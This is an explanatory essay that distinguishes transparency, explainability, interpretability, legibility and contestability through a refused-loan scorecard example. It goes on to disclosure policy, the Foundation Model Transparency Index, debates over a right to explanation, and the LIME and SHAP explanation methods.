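# How Legibility, Transparency, Explainability, Interpretability and Contestability Differ

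## Five terms and the questions they answer

Legibility, transparency, explainability, interpretability and contestability are different properties that people want in systems that make decisions about them or act on their behalf, from a bank's scoring table to a language model that writes software. Lawmakers, engineers and philosophers use the five words to express roughly the same hope, that people can keep some control over systems that affect them or that they are responsible for, and many writers treat some of the words as synonyms. The example of a refused loan is enough to show how they differ.

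### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a scorecard, a table that turns facts about an applicant into points, and accepts anyone who scores at least 95. A recorded income between 24,000 and 30,000 euros earns 40 points, and one between 30,000 and 36,000 earns 55. Her credit history earns 20 points and her level of debt earns 25. The bank's file puts her income in the lower band, so she scores 40 + 20 + 25 = 85, and the bank refuses her.

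The file lists the wrong income. She earns 31,000 euros, so her score should be 55 + 20 + 25 = 100, and the bank should have accepted her under its own rule. The arithmetic was correct and nobody acted in bad faith.

*Transparency* means that information about a system, its makers or its use is available to some audience, whether or not that audience understands it. Suppose the bank publishes documentation on its website listing the factors it scores, the points for each band and the cut-off. She can look all this up, and so can a journalist or a rival bank.

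*Explainability* means that someone can say why a system produced a particular output, or why it behaves as it does. Here she gets a letter stating that her income was too low. That reason is accurate as a description of the calculation, because the next income band would have put her over the cut-off.

A system has *interpretability* when a person can follow how it actually works, either because its makers built it simple or because researchers have analysed its internals. A scorecard is simple by construction, so once she has the table and her recorded details, she can repeat the sum by hand and get 85. Nobody can do that with a neural network of many millions of learned numbers, so the only way to follow how it works is to analyse its internals.

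*Legibility* means that a particular observer can tell what they need to know, such as a goal, a state or a line of reasoning, from what they see. For the applicant, that might be a notice she can take in at a glance, such as "Refused: 85 points, 95 needed." A row of internal codes may mean nothing to her, even if it is legible to the clerk who works with them every day.

Finally, *contestability* means that someone affected by a decision or a system can challenge it before a body able to change it. She appeals and submits her payslips, and a reviewer who can overturn the refusal examines them. A complaints line whose staff cannot change the decision would not count.

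### One question, three names

The literature uses these terms less consistently than this. The applicant's most natural question, why the bank refused her, falls under a different term in each of three works, though none of the choices is unreasonable. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the question of how a system produced a specific output under interpretability, and keeps transparency for how people designed, tested and govern the system. *Transparent AI* (2025) puts the question of why a model made a particular decision under explainability, and keeps interpretability for how the model works internally. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, give a rejected job candidate's "why" as an example of a transparency question.

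People in explainable AI, the field that builds methods for explaining what machine-learning models do, regularly complain about this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes "pervasive terminological ambiguity" in the field. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three incompatible positions on how interpretability and explainability relate. Some writers hold that a model with visible mechanisms is explainable by default, so interpretability comes first. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Still others use the two words interchangeably, as did seven of the 15 people from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). However, more researchers now distinguish between the two, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026).

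A loose definition can also accidentally guarantee that a claim is true. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency as the accessibility and understandability of a system's internal mechanisms and decision processes to people without a technical background. On that definition, a bank that publishes its entire points table is not transparent if lay applicants cannot follow it. The claim that transparency brings understanding is then true by definition, so observing real readers cannot test it. Someone could test the claim if transparency meant only that the information was available.

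Definitions of contestability differ in a similar way. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They contrast this with an older, broader definition by Alfrink and colleagues, which centres on a procedure that lets humans intervene. A sufficiently informative letter could meet Huang and Grote's definition even if there were no body to hear an appeal, though they grant that a successful challenge also depends on background conditions such as the law. The definition given above centres on procedure, because a payslip changes nothing until it reaches someone who can act on it.

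Legibility is mostly absent from these disputes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists seven terms for doctors who use AI to read tissue slides and gives a core question for each. The list includes transparency and contestability but not legibility, a term used mainly in robotics and political theory.

### Four blanks

Much of the confusion about these terms comes from what speakers leave out. The claim "the system is transparent" is incomplete until the speaker says what is transparent, to whom, about what, and for what purpose. The same is true of calling a system legible, explainable, interpretable or contestable.

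*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) treats a system as explainable only with respect to certain aspects and a target group. It expresses the hope that particular domains will eventually settle what needs explaining to whom, so that the word "explainable" alone can serve as shorthand. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four formal definitions of an explainable system, only one of which included a goal. In their own definition, a system $S_E$ in a context $C_E$ can use some means $M$ to produce an explanation $E$ for a target group $G$ with a goal $\theta$. The explanation is of a matter $X$ belonging to a system $S_X$ in a context $C_X$.

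Naming two systems in that formula is useful, though it looks fussy, because the system that gives an explanation can be separate from the one it explains. In Leue and colleagues' example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself. Similarly, a bank can use one program to score applicants and another to draft the letters. A salesperson who calls such a product explainable may mean either program.

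Brännström and colleagues define transparency relative to an audience. Under their definition, a system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can answer that person's legitimate questions, those that follow from their rights, duties and responsibilities. They deliberately set aside whether the person would understand the answer. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) likewise bases meaningful transparency on a relation between the information, its audience and the surrounding social and technical system.

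For the loan, the blanks might look like this:

| Claim | What | To whom | About what | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | the bank's scoring method | anyone who visits the website | factors, points and cut-off | comparing lenders before applying |
| Explainable | the refusal | the applicant | why she fell short | deciding what to do next |
| Interpretable | the scorecard | anyone who can add | how recorded facts become a score | checking the arithmetic |
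| Legible | the notice | the applicant, on one reading | the result and the shortfall | seeing where she stands |
| Contestable | the refusal | the applicant | the recorded income | getting the loan |

When people call something transparent or legible without specifying to whom or about what, they can disagree without contradicting each other. The bank can correctly call its scoring transparent because its regulator holds the full documentation, while the applicant, who has seen none of it, can correctly call the same scoring opaque. Likewise, a notice can be legible about the result but omit the income figure the bank used.

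People most often forget to fill in the purpose. The applicant can treat the sentence "your income was too low" as *recourse*, advice on what she could change about herself to get a different decision, or as a lead for a challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes these uses by what they assume. Recourse takes the decision as valid, while contestation starts from the possibility that it is mistaken. For this applicant, the recourse advice would be to earn more than 30,000 euros, which she already does.

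The purpose also determines what information she needs. Brännström and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski as saying that people with a right to correction need to see errors, while people with a right against discrimination need to see which factors counted.

### Who holds what

Four parties recur in the "to whom" blank. The *developer* builds the system; here, say, it is a firm that worked out the points from records of past loans. The *deployer* uses it to make decisions, which is the bank's role. The *decision subject* is the person whom the decision concerns, in this case the applicant. An *overseer* is anyone whose job is to check the system or step in, such as a regulator, an auditor or a member of staff who reviews refusals. (The European Union's AI Act says "provider" where others say developer.)

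The developer knows why the higher band gets 55 points rather than 50, the bank has the file with the wrong figure in it, and only the applicant knows offhand what she earns. Nobody could find the error from the scorecard alone, because it is a mismatch between the bank's file and her payslips.

Brännström and colleagues encountered this kind of division when they studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. They argue that dividing legal duties between provider and deployer also divides the questions people can ask and the information that would answer them. They criticize several official assessment tools, including the European Commission's ALTAI checklist, for tending to reflect one actor's perspective, usually the developer's.

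### Two meanings of correction

"Correcting a mistake" can mean reversing a single wrong decision or repairing the system that made it. The reviewer reverses the decision by entering 31,000 euros, so the score becomes 100 and the applicant gets her loan. If the bank's software had imported out-of-date income figures for her and hundreds of other applicants, repairing the system would mean fixing the import and perhaps scoring those people again.

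A bank can grant one persistent applicant her loan without fixing the faulty import, or fix the import for future customers without reopening her case.

Freiesleben and colleagues list grounds on which a decision maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision. One is wrong information about a person, where the right information would change the outcome, and the applicant's case fits this ground. Huang and Grote make a related distinction between asking whether anyone should use a model on a whole population and challenging one decision that it produced. They assign the first task to developers and the institutions that decide, who must show that the model is reliable, and the second to the decision subject, who must detect the error in her own case. A model that treats two groups alike on average may still wrong a member of either, so evidence that the model works well overall does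 not settle her complaint.

Challenges can also aim at either target. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. They distinguish individual contestation from collective action. Hundreds of applicants affected by the same import error have a stronger case for getting it fixed than one applicant does.

### The chain

Many people value the first four properties because they expect them to lead to correction. In credit, this expectation dates back at least to 1976, when the US Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit and a Senate report predicted that applicants would learn where their credit status was deficient. The report's examples, reprinted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, included a short residence in the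 area and a recent change of job. In a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, cited the report's further point that applicants who knew the reasons could act "to rectify the mistake" if a lender had acted on misinformation. The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but the withdrawal did not change the underlying statute and regulations, according to NCLC (2025).

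Schmude and colleagues find a similar line of thought in the European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI. Trustworthy systems have to be transparent, and developers and deployers make them so by making decisions explainable to the people concerned. The explanation gives those people the information they need to contest them.

When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives the consumer the right to receive a comprehensible explanation, express a point of view and request a review of the decision (text reproduced by Lawplayer). Member states have had to apply the directive's measures since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

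The argument is that if the bank discloses its method or explains its decision, the applicant will understand the decision and find the error, which the bank will then correct. To understand the decision from the letter, she has to grasp how income counted. To find the error, she has to discover that the bank's figure differs from her own. The bank corrects the error only if somebody there changes the figure. It may then reverse its decision for her, fix the problem for everyone, or both.

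The same argument can be made about other people. For example, an engineer reads the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, and so understands what the model is doing. The engineer therefore notices that the model is about to delete the wrong files, and so stops it and fixes the fault.

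## The case for transparency as disclosure

The oldest version of this argument is about governments. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted officials to work under constant public scrutiny, and as early as 1791 he devoted a chapter to publicity in an essay on parliamentary procedure, collected in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham*. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* describes a more elaborate scheme from his later constitutional writing. Bentham imagined a "Public Opinion Tribunal" made up of anyone in the world who took an interest in what officials did. It had no fixed membership or rules, and he admitted that it was a fiction, though a useful one. Its members would listen to debates, hold meetings, write about politics and pass judgment. Their only immediate power was publicity, so Bentham's scheme gave officials a legal duty to produce the information the public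 needed to judge them.

Bentham expected publicity to work alongside penalties. In his scheme, electors could remove officials and order their trial for misconduct, so an official who ignored public opinion risked losing the job.

The American lawyer Louis Brandeis, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote in *Other People's Money* (1913) that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". Many advocates of disclosure have since repeated the line as a slogan. According to *The Mixed Blessings of Financial Transparency*, this repetition has made careful analysis of the subject harder.

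Brandeis's proposal was much narrower than the slogan. Investment banks took large commissions for selling companies' shares and bonds, and small investors did not know how large. Brandeis wanted the law to make bankers print their commissions in every circular and advertisement, in "good, large type", but not to fix the amounts. He expected investors to refuse to buy when they saw an excessive charge, which would force the bankers to charge less. As evidence, he cited nine recent issues in London, worth $135.8 million in total, of which the public had taken up only about 10%. The *Daily Mail* thought that investors were holding back because the underwriters could use their commissions to sell at lower prices later. This is thin support, because it relies on one newspaper's explanation of why people did not buy.

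Brandeis also saw that disclosure could fail if companies filed the facts only with a government office. He compared this to a food law that let manufacturers deposit their ingredient lists with a department instead of printing them on the label. He blamed the failure of a similar British effort partly on companies filing their statements only with an official.

### The action cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a research project on transparency policy at Harvard, worked out a general model of this mechanism. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call it the "action cycle", and it is also central to Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book. Their favourite example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. The cycle has six steps:

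1. A government requires disclosure. In 1997 the county adopted a rule that restaurants must display hygiene grades.
2. New information appears. Inspectors score each restaurant on a 100-point checklist, with points off for things like rodent droppings, and the restaurant puts an A, B or C in its window.
3. Users take the information in. A customer sees the letter at the door, at the moment of deciding where to eat.
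4. Users act on it. Some customers go to a restaurant with a better grade.
5. The discloser notices. The owner of a C-graded restaurant sees revenue fall and connects this with the grade.
6. The discloser responds. The owner cleans up the kitchen.

Early research on the Los Angeles grades by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. However, the finding about hospitals did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it in 2019 with better data. Fung and colleagues say that a disclosure policy has *effects* if it changes what people do, but is *effective* only if those changes significantly advance the policy's goal. The grades had effects, but it is less clear that they made diners healthier.

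Disclosure often achieves less than that. After studying eighteen policies, Fung, Graham and Weil concluded in *Full Disclosure* that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. They argue that information changes behaviour only when it becomes "embedded" in the routines by which people make decisions. Users have to think it worth having, get it at the right time and place, and be able to understand it. A grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. Statistics on medical errors mostly do not, even though in 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year and found some hospitals ten times safer than others. Patients rarely plan a hospital stay far ahead, their insurance limits where they can go, and they tend to ask their doctor or family rather than read a report card.

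People may also understand the information but have no way to use it. According to Fung and colleagues, labels on hazardous substances at work have had little impact, partly because workers have few other jobs to go to and little power to change their working conditions.

The later steps can fail too. A cereal company whose sugary brands are losing sales may conclude that a rival has better advertising, when in fact shoppers have started reading the labels. A carmaker may understand why buyers are avoiding a model that rolls over easily, but need three or four years to design a new one.

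Disclosure can work better than the cycle suggests, because companies may respond before anyone has read anything. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their emissions figures. This is probably the best evidence for Brandeis's side, since the prospect of scrutiny was enough to prompt the promises. But it also gives companies a reason to improve their figures instead of reducing pollution. Some manufacturers may have switched to chemicals that were not on the list, and others only changed how they estimated their emissions.

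The cycle also corrects systems rather than individual decisions, so it does not help an applicant whose file lists the wrong income. The pressure comes from people who can go elsewhere, as diners can, but someone claiming a state benefit usually cannot choose a different agency. Disclosure to claimants therefore has to work through votes, courts or the press.

### Other things people call transparent

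So far, transparency has meant publishing facts, but the word has several other meanings in English. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, trace its appeal to a metaphor that treats knowing as seeing. This metaphor makes a transparent thing sound like one we already understand, and makes a "black box" sound bad even when no one has said what is wrong with it.

The most familiar legal sense of transparency is access to documents. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives the public a right to information held by executive agencies, with exceptions for matters like national security and trade secrets. A different sense is openness about who decides and on what grounds. A council could release ten thousand pages about a welfare algorithm without revealing which official chose it or why. It could also name the official and give the reasons without releasing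 any documents.

*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) notes that computer scientists often call a model transparent when a person can follow its workings. This is interpretability, and it doesn't require publication. The bank's scorecard would be just as simple if the bank kept it secret.

Interface designers use "transparent" to mean nearly the opposite. They call a tool transparent when people stop noticing it and attend only to the task, as a practised driver stops noticing the steering wheel. Likewise, an engineer may call a switch to a backup server "transparent to the user", meaning the user never finds out. A designer and a regulator who both ask for a transparent system may therefore want incompatible things.

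Even when transparency means disclosure, it matters who can see whom. David Heald, a scholar of public finance, distinguishes four directions in his 2006 essay "Varieties of Transparency". Transparency runs upwards when superiors can observe their subordinates, and downwards when the ruled can observe their rulers. It runs inwards when outsiders can see into an organisation, and outwards when the organisation can see what is happening around it. Bentham designed institutions for both upwards and downwards transparency. His panopticon was a prison in which guards could watch every inmate unseen, while his Public Opinion Tribunal subjected officials to public scrutiny. Transparency can also favour one side, as when a bank knows an applicant's entire credit history but she knows nothing about how it scores her.

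### What AI developers publish

AI disclosure mostly takes the form of documents. A *model card* briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A *system card* is usually longer and describes how a developer tested a model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added before release. An *algorithm register* is a public list of the automated systems that a government body uses, with their purposes and a contact. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched early registers in 2020.

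Companies also report on misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report whose cases included a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, use that report to argue that companies should decide who a disclosure is for before writing it. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer, but they probably mean little to an investor, who wants to know where the serious risks are and which executive answers for them. Some readers want to know about the model, others about the product built around it, and others about the company. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.)

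The most systematic attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific question about what the company discloses. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and energy. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, from the number of users to how often the company enforces its acceptable use rules. One of these is whether users can see the intermediate text a model generates before its answer.

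| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | reports from 7 companies, the team's own research on 6 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the latter two disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

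The fall in the mean score from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49 and the drop roughly half as large. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

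DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, even though both publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone with the right hardware can download and run these models, but they can learn very little from the weights about where the training data came from or who uses the model.

The index itself tests the action cycle by using a public score to press companies to disclose information. It seemed to work in 2024, when companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But in 2025, only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. They may disclose more because corporate buyers ask for documentation and can switch suppliers if they don't get it, while few people choose a chatbot by its transparency score.

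### Who reads it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects in "Transparency and the Ethics of Communication" (2006) that disclosure is not communication, because an organisation can make information public without anyone receiving it. Communication needs an audience that can follow the material and judge whether it is true and how far to rely on it. Brandeis would have agreed with at least part of this, since he had contempt for statements filed in government offices. Privacy notices are a modern example, since several studies that Larsson and colleagues review suggest that most consumers do not understand them.

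Defenders of disclosure reply that most people don't need to read the documents themselves, because journalists, auditors, researchers and campaigners read on their behalf. The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure* described citizen groups and the press using disclosed information to publicise failures and push for improvements. Fung and colleagues give many examples, including environmental groups that have turned pollution data into factory rankings searchable by zip code, and some large employers that analyse hospital safety data for their staff. Larsson and Heintz cite Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman's related argument that algorithmic transparency needs a "critical audience", people with the skill and motive to examine what is published.

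I think this reply succeeds against the complaint that ordinary people can't follow technical documents.

Relying on expert intermediaries is a weaker answer to O'Neill's demand that the audience be able to assess what it reads, because experts need the right material too. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable, so even a specialist cannot tell how much a published score is worth. Intermediaries also have their own interests. Fung and colleagues point out that a local environmental group may exaggerate a danger to attract members, and residents who trust it may move house for no good reason.

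In "Seeing without Knowing" (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that even a capable observer may not come to understand a system by looking inside it. An algorithm's results depend on the people who supply its data, the staff who act on its output and the institutions that rely on it, and none of these are in the code. As Larsson and Heintz summarise the argument, accountability requires looking *across* such a system as well as inside it. Ananny and Crawford add that an organisation can disclose its misconduct and carry on if nobody has the power to punish or embarrass it.

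This is partly an argument for disclosing different things, and the index already covers data workers' pay, oversight bodies and protection for whistleblowers, all outside the model. But publishing more facts does not give people the power to act on them, which Bentham's electors had because they could dismiss officials and Brandeis's investors had because they could keep their money. Fung accepts that disclosure is sometimes not enough. In CommonWealth Beacon's interview *Archon Fung*, he said that mortgage lending also required more traditional regulation, because some of the trouble arose well upstream of the borrower.

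In "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), Joshua Kroll and six co-authors address the more specific demand that organisations publish their source code, and argue that doing so is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. In one of their examples, a visa lottery, someone who reads the code cannot tell whether officials ran that code, or whether they ran it repeatedly until a friend won. With machine learning, the code reveals even less, because the rule that decides cases comes from the training data. Larsson and Heintz make a similar point about discrimination, which usually emerges from the combination of data and algorithm, so a reviewer is unlikely to find it in the code.

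Kroll and colleagues argue that an agency does not need to disclose its code because it can use cryptography instead. Before making any decisions, the agency can publish a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope containing its rule. Later it can publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the sealed rule produced a given result but does not reveal the rule. Outsiders can then check that the agency fixed its rule in advance and applied the same one to everybody.

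Disclosing evidence instead of code is still disclosure, so this approach refines the case for transparency more than it refutes it. But it would not have helped the refused loan applicant, because the proof would only confirm her score of 85.

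## The case for explaining decisions

Even with proof that the bank followed its own rule, the applicant would not know what to do about her score of 85. She would probably rather have a reason for the decision. Advocates of explainability argue that institutions owe her one and can provide it even when the system behind the decision is too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Why institutions owe people reasons

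The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh develops the first claim in detail in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities execute Josef K. before he learns the charge against him or the rules of the process. She sees something similar in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a scoring model to identify weak teachers and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody able to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

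Vredenburgh thinks people in this position lack *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to decision makers and pursue them within an institution. This includes having an informed say in what the rules should be, planning around the rules, such as by paying off a debt before applying for a loan, and holding decision makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability, since there is little point in working towards a loan for years if a clerical error can get the application rejected and nobody will fix it.

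She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods such as credit.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants do not have that help and would not know why employers thought the test was relevant, so they could not judge whether it was.

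The difficulty of providing useful explanations is a harder problem for Vredenburgh's argument. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and writing a different one for each person would heavily burden the institution. She proposes that institutions explain their rules at a high level and provide free experts to help people use them, much as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana tried automating its welfare eligibility process, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature they had forgotten.

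Other philosophers doubt that this right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. In most other cases, they argue, the right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it. The refused loan gives their view some support, since a copy of the bank's record would expose the wrong income at least as well as a list of reasons would.

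In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can check it. But decision makers sometimes have to discover what matters as they go, and requiring such explanations from them would make their decisions worse. Self-advocacy by itself therefore cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in some cases. This objection seems stronger for a publisher choosing novels than for a bank using a scorecard, because the bank fixed its criteria before anyone applied.

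### What people want when they ask why

Even if the bank owes the applicant an explanation, it still has to work out what counts as one. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about this. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

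Miller's central finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else, which he calls the *foil*. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well.

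The applicant might want to know why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, why it refused her but accepted a colleague, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year. Each question needs a different answer. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) treats the answers as separate types of explanation, which compare a person's case with a hypothetical outcome, someone else's case or their own past.

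A foil can make explaining much easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. But people often don't state the foil, so the system's designer has to find a way to ask for it or guess it.

Miller also found that people select one or two causes from the enormous number behind any event, and don't expect to hear the rest. Explanation is social too, since a good explainer considers what the other person already believes and may have to answer follow-up questions. He concludes that showing someone a chain of causes is not enough to explain an event, and that citing causes works better than citing statistics. By that standard, the applicant would learn little from hearing that people with her score often default.

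However, selection gives the explainer a lot of power. Miller notes that explainer and listener may have different goals, and that an explainer who wants to win trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with one more likely to be true. A bank could use his findings to reduce complaints just as well as to help applicants understand its decisions.

### Reasons without opening the model

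If people want only one or two causes, an explanation does not have to convey how the whole model works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) similarly proposes describing how a decision depended on facts about the person. Most researchers had taken explaining an algorithm to mean conveying its internal logic. In the paper's example, an applicant learns that the bank refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

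They thought such a statement could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, without seeing inside the model. It also lets a company keep its trade secrets and does not reveal anyone else's data.

This is a *post-hoc explanation*, one that somebody produces after the output, usually with a separate method, without making the system itself simpler. Three of the best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals. Zhong points out that such methods draw on different evidence and answer different questions, so they can give different accounts of the same refusal. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that important decisions call for models simple enough not to need them.)

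### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case, just as a curved road is nearly straight over a few metres. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the case in components that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of an image, even if the model uses something more obscure.
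2. Make many variants of the case by removing components at random.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few components. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Mathematically, the last step looks for a simple model $g$ that minimises

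$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the original model, $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is its description in recognisable components, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. A limit on the number of components keeps $g$ short enough to read.

For the scorecard, we can make a variant by swapping some of the applicant's points for the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages are 50 for income, 30 for credit history and 25 for debt, a total of 105. Swapping either her income points or her credit history points raises her score from 85 to 95, and swapping both raises it to 105. Swapping her debt points changes nothing. The linear model that fits these results starts at 105 and subtracts 10 for her recorded income and 10 for her credit history. The fit is perfect because the scorecard is itself a sum. With a neural network, the linear model would usually be an approximation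 that holds only near her case.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how useful explanations can be with a program that sorted online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94% of posts that had been kept out of its training. But LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The program had learned a quirk of the collection, which the accuracy test could not reveal because the test posts had the same quirk. Knowing this, the researchers could see how to repair the program.

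This is good evidence that explanations can help developers find faults. The explanation helped because anyone can see that "Posting" is a silly reason to call a text atheist. But a lender ought to consider income, so nothing in the applicant's explanation would look odd to an engineer.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them in a method called SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input features. For an applicant, SHAP starts with the average output, which is the best guess before looking at her file. It then adds her features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over every possible order.

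For a feature $i$ from a set $F$ of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the *marginal contribution* of $i$, the change in the expected output when we learn $i$ after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

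For the applicant, the calculation is easy:

| Feature | Her points | Average points | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Credit history | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Debt | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 105 | −20 |

The contributions add up to 85 − 105 = −20, the gap between her score and the average. The order makes no difference because the scorecard adds each feature separately.

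It would matter if we explained the decision instead of the score. With average points in every category, an applicant scores 105 and gets the loan. If we put in only this applicant's income, the total is 95, which is still enough, and the same is true if we put in only her credit history. With both, the total is 85 and the bank refuses. Whichever of the two we add second therefore seems to cause the entire refusal, and averaging over the orders gives each of them half the blame. (This takes a shortcut by using average points. Strictly, SHAP would average the decisions over many applicants.)

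Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a theorem. Among all methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, including LIME, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, a feature missing from the case must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights can break the first or last condition, but Lundberg and Lee found different weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values.

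The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

The numbers are also easy to misread, since each one is a comparison with the average. Debt gets a zero because the applicant's debt is average, even though the scorecard gives debt plenty of weight. For someone with heavy debts, it might be the main reason for refusal.

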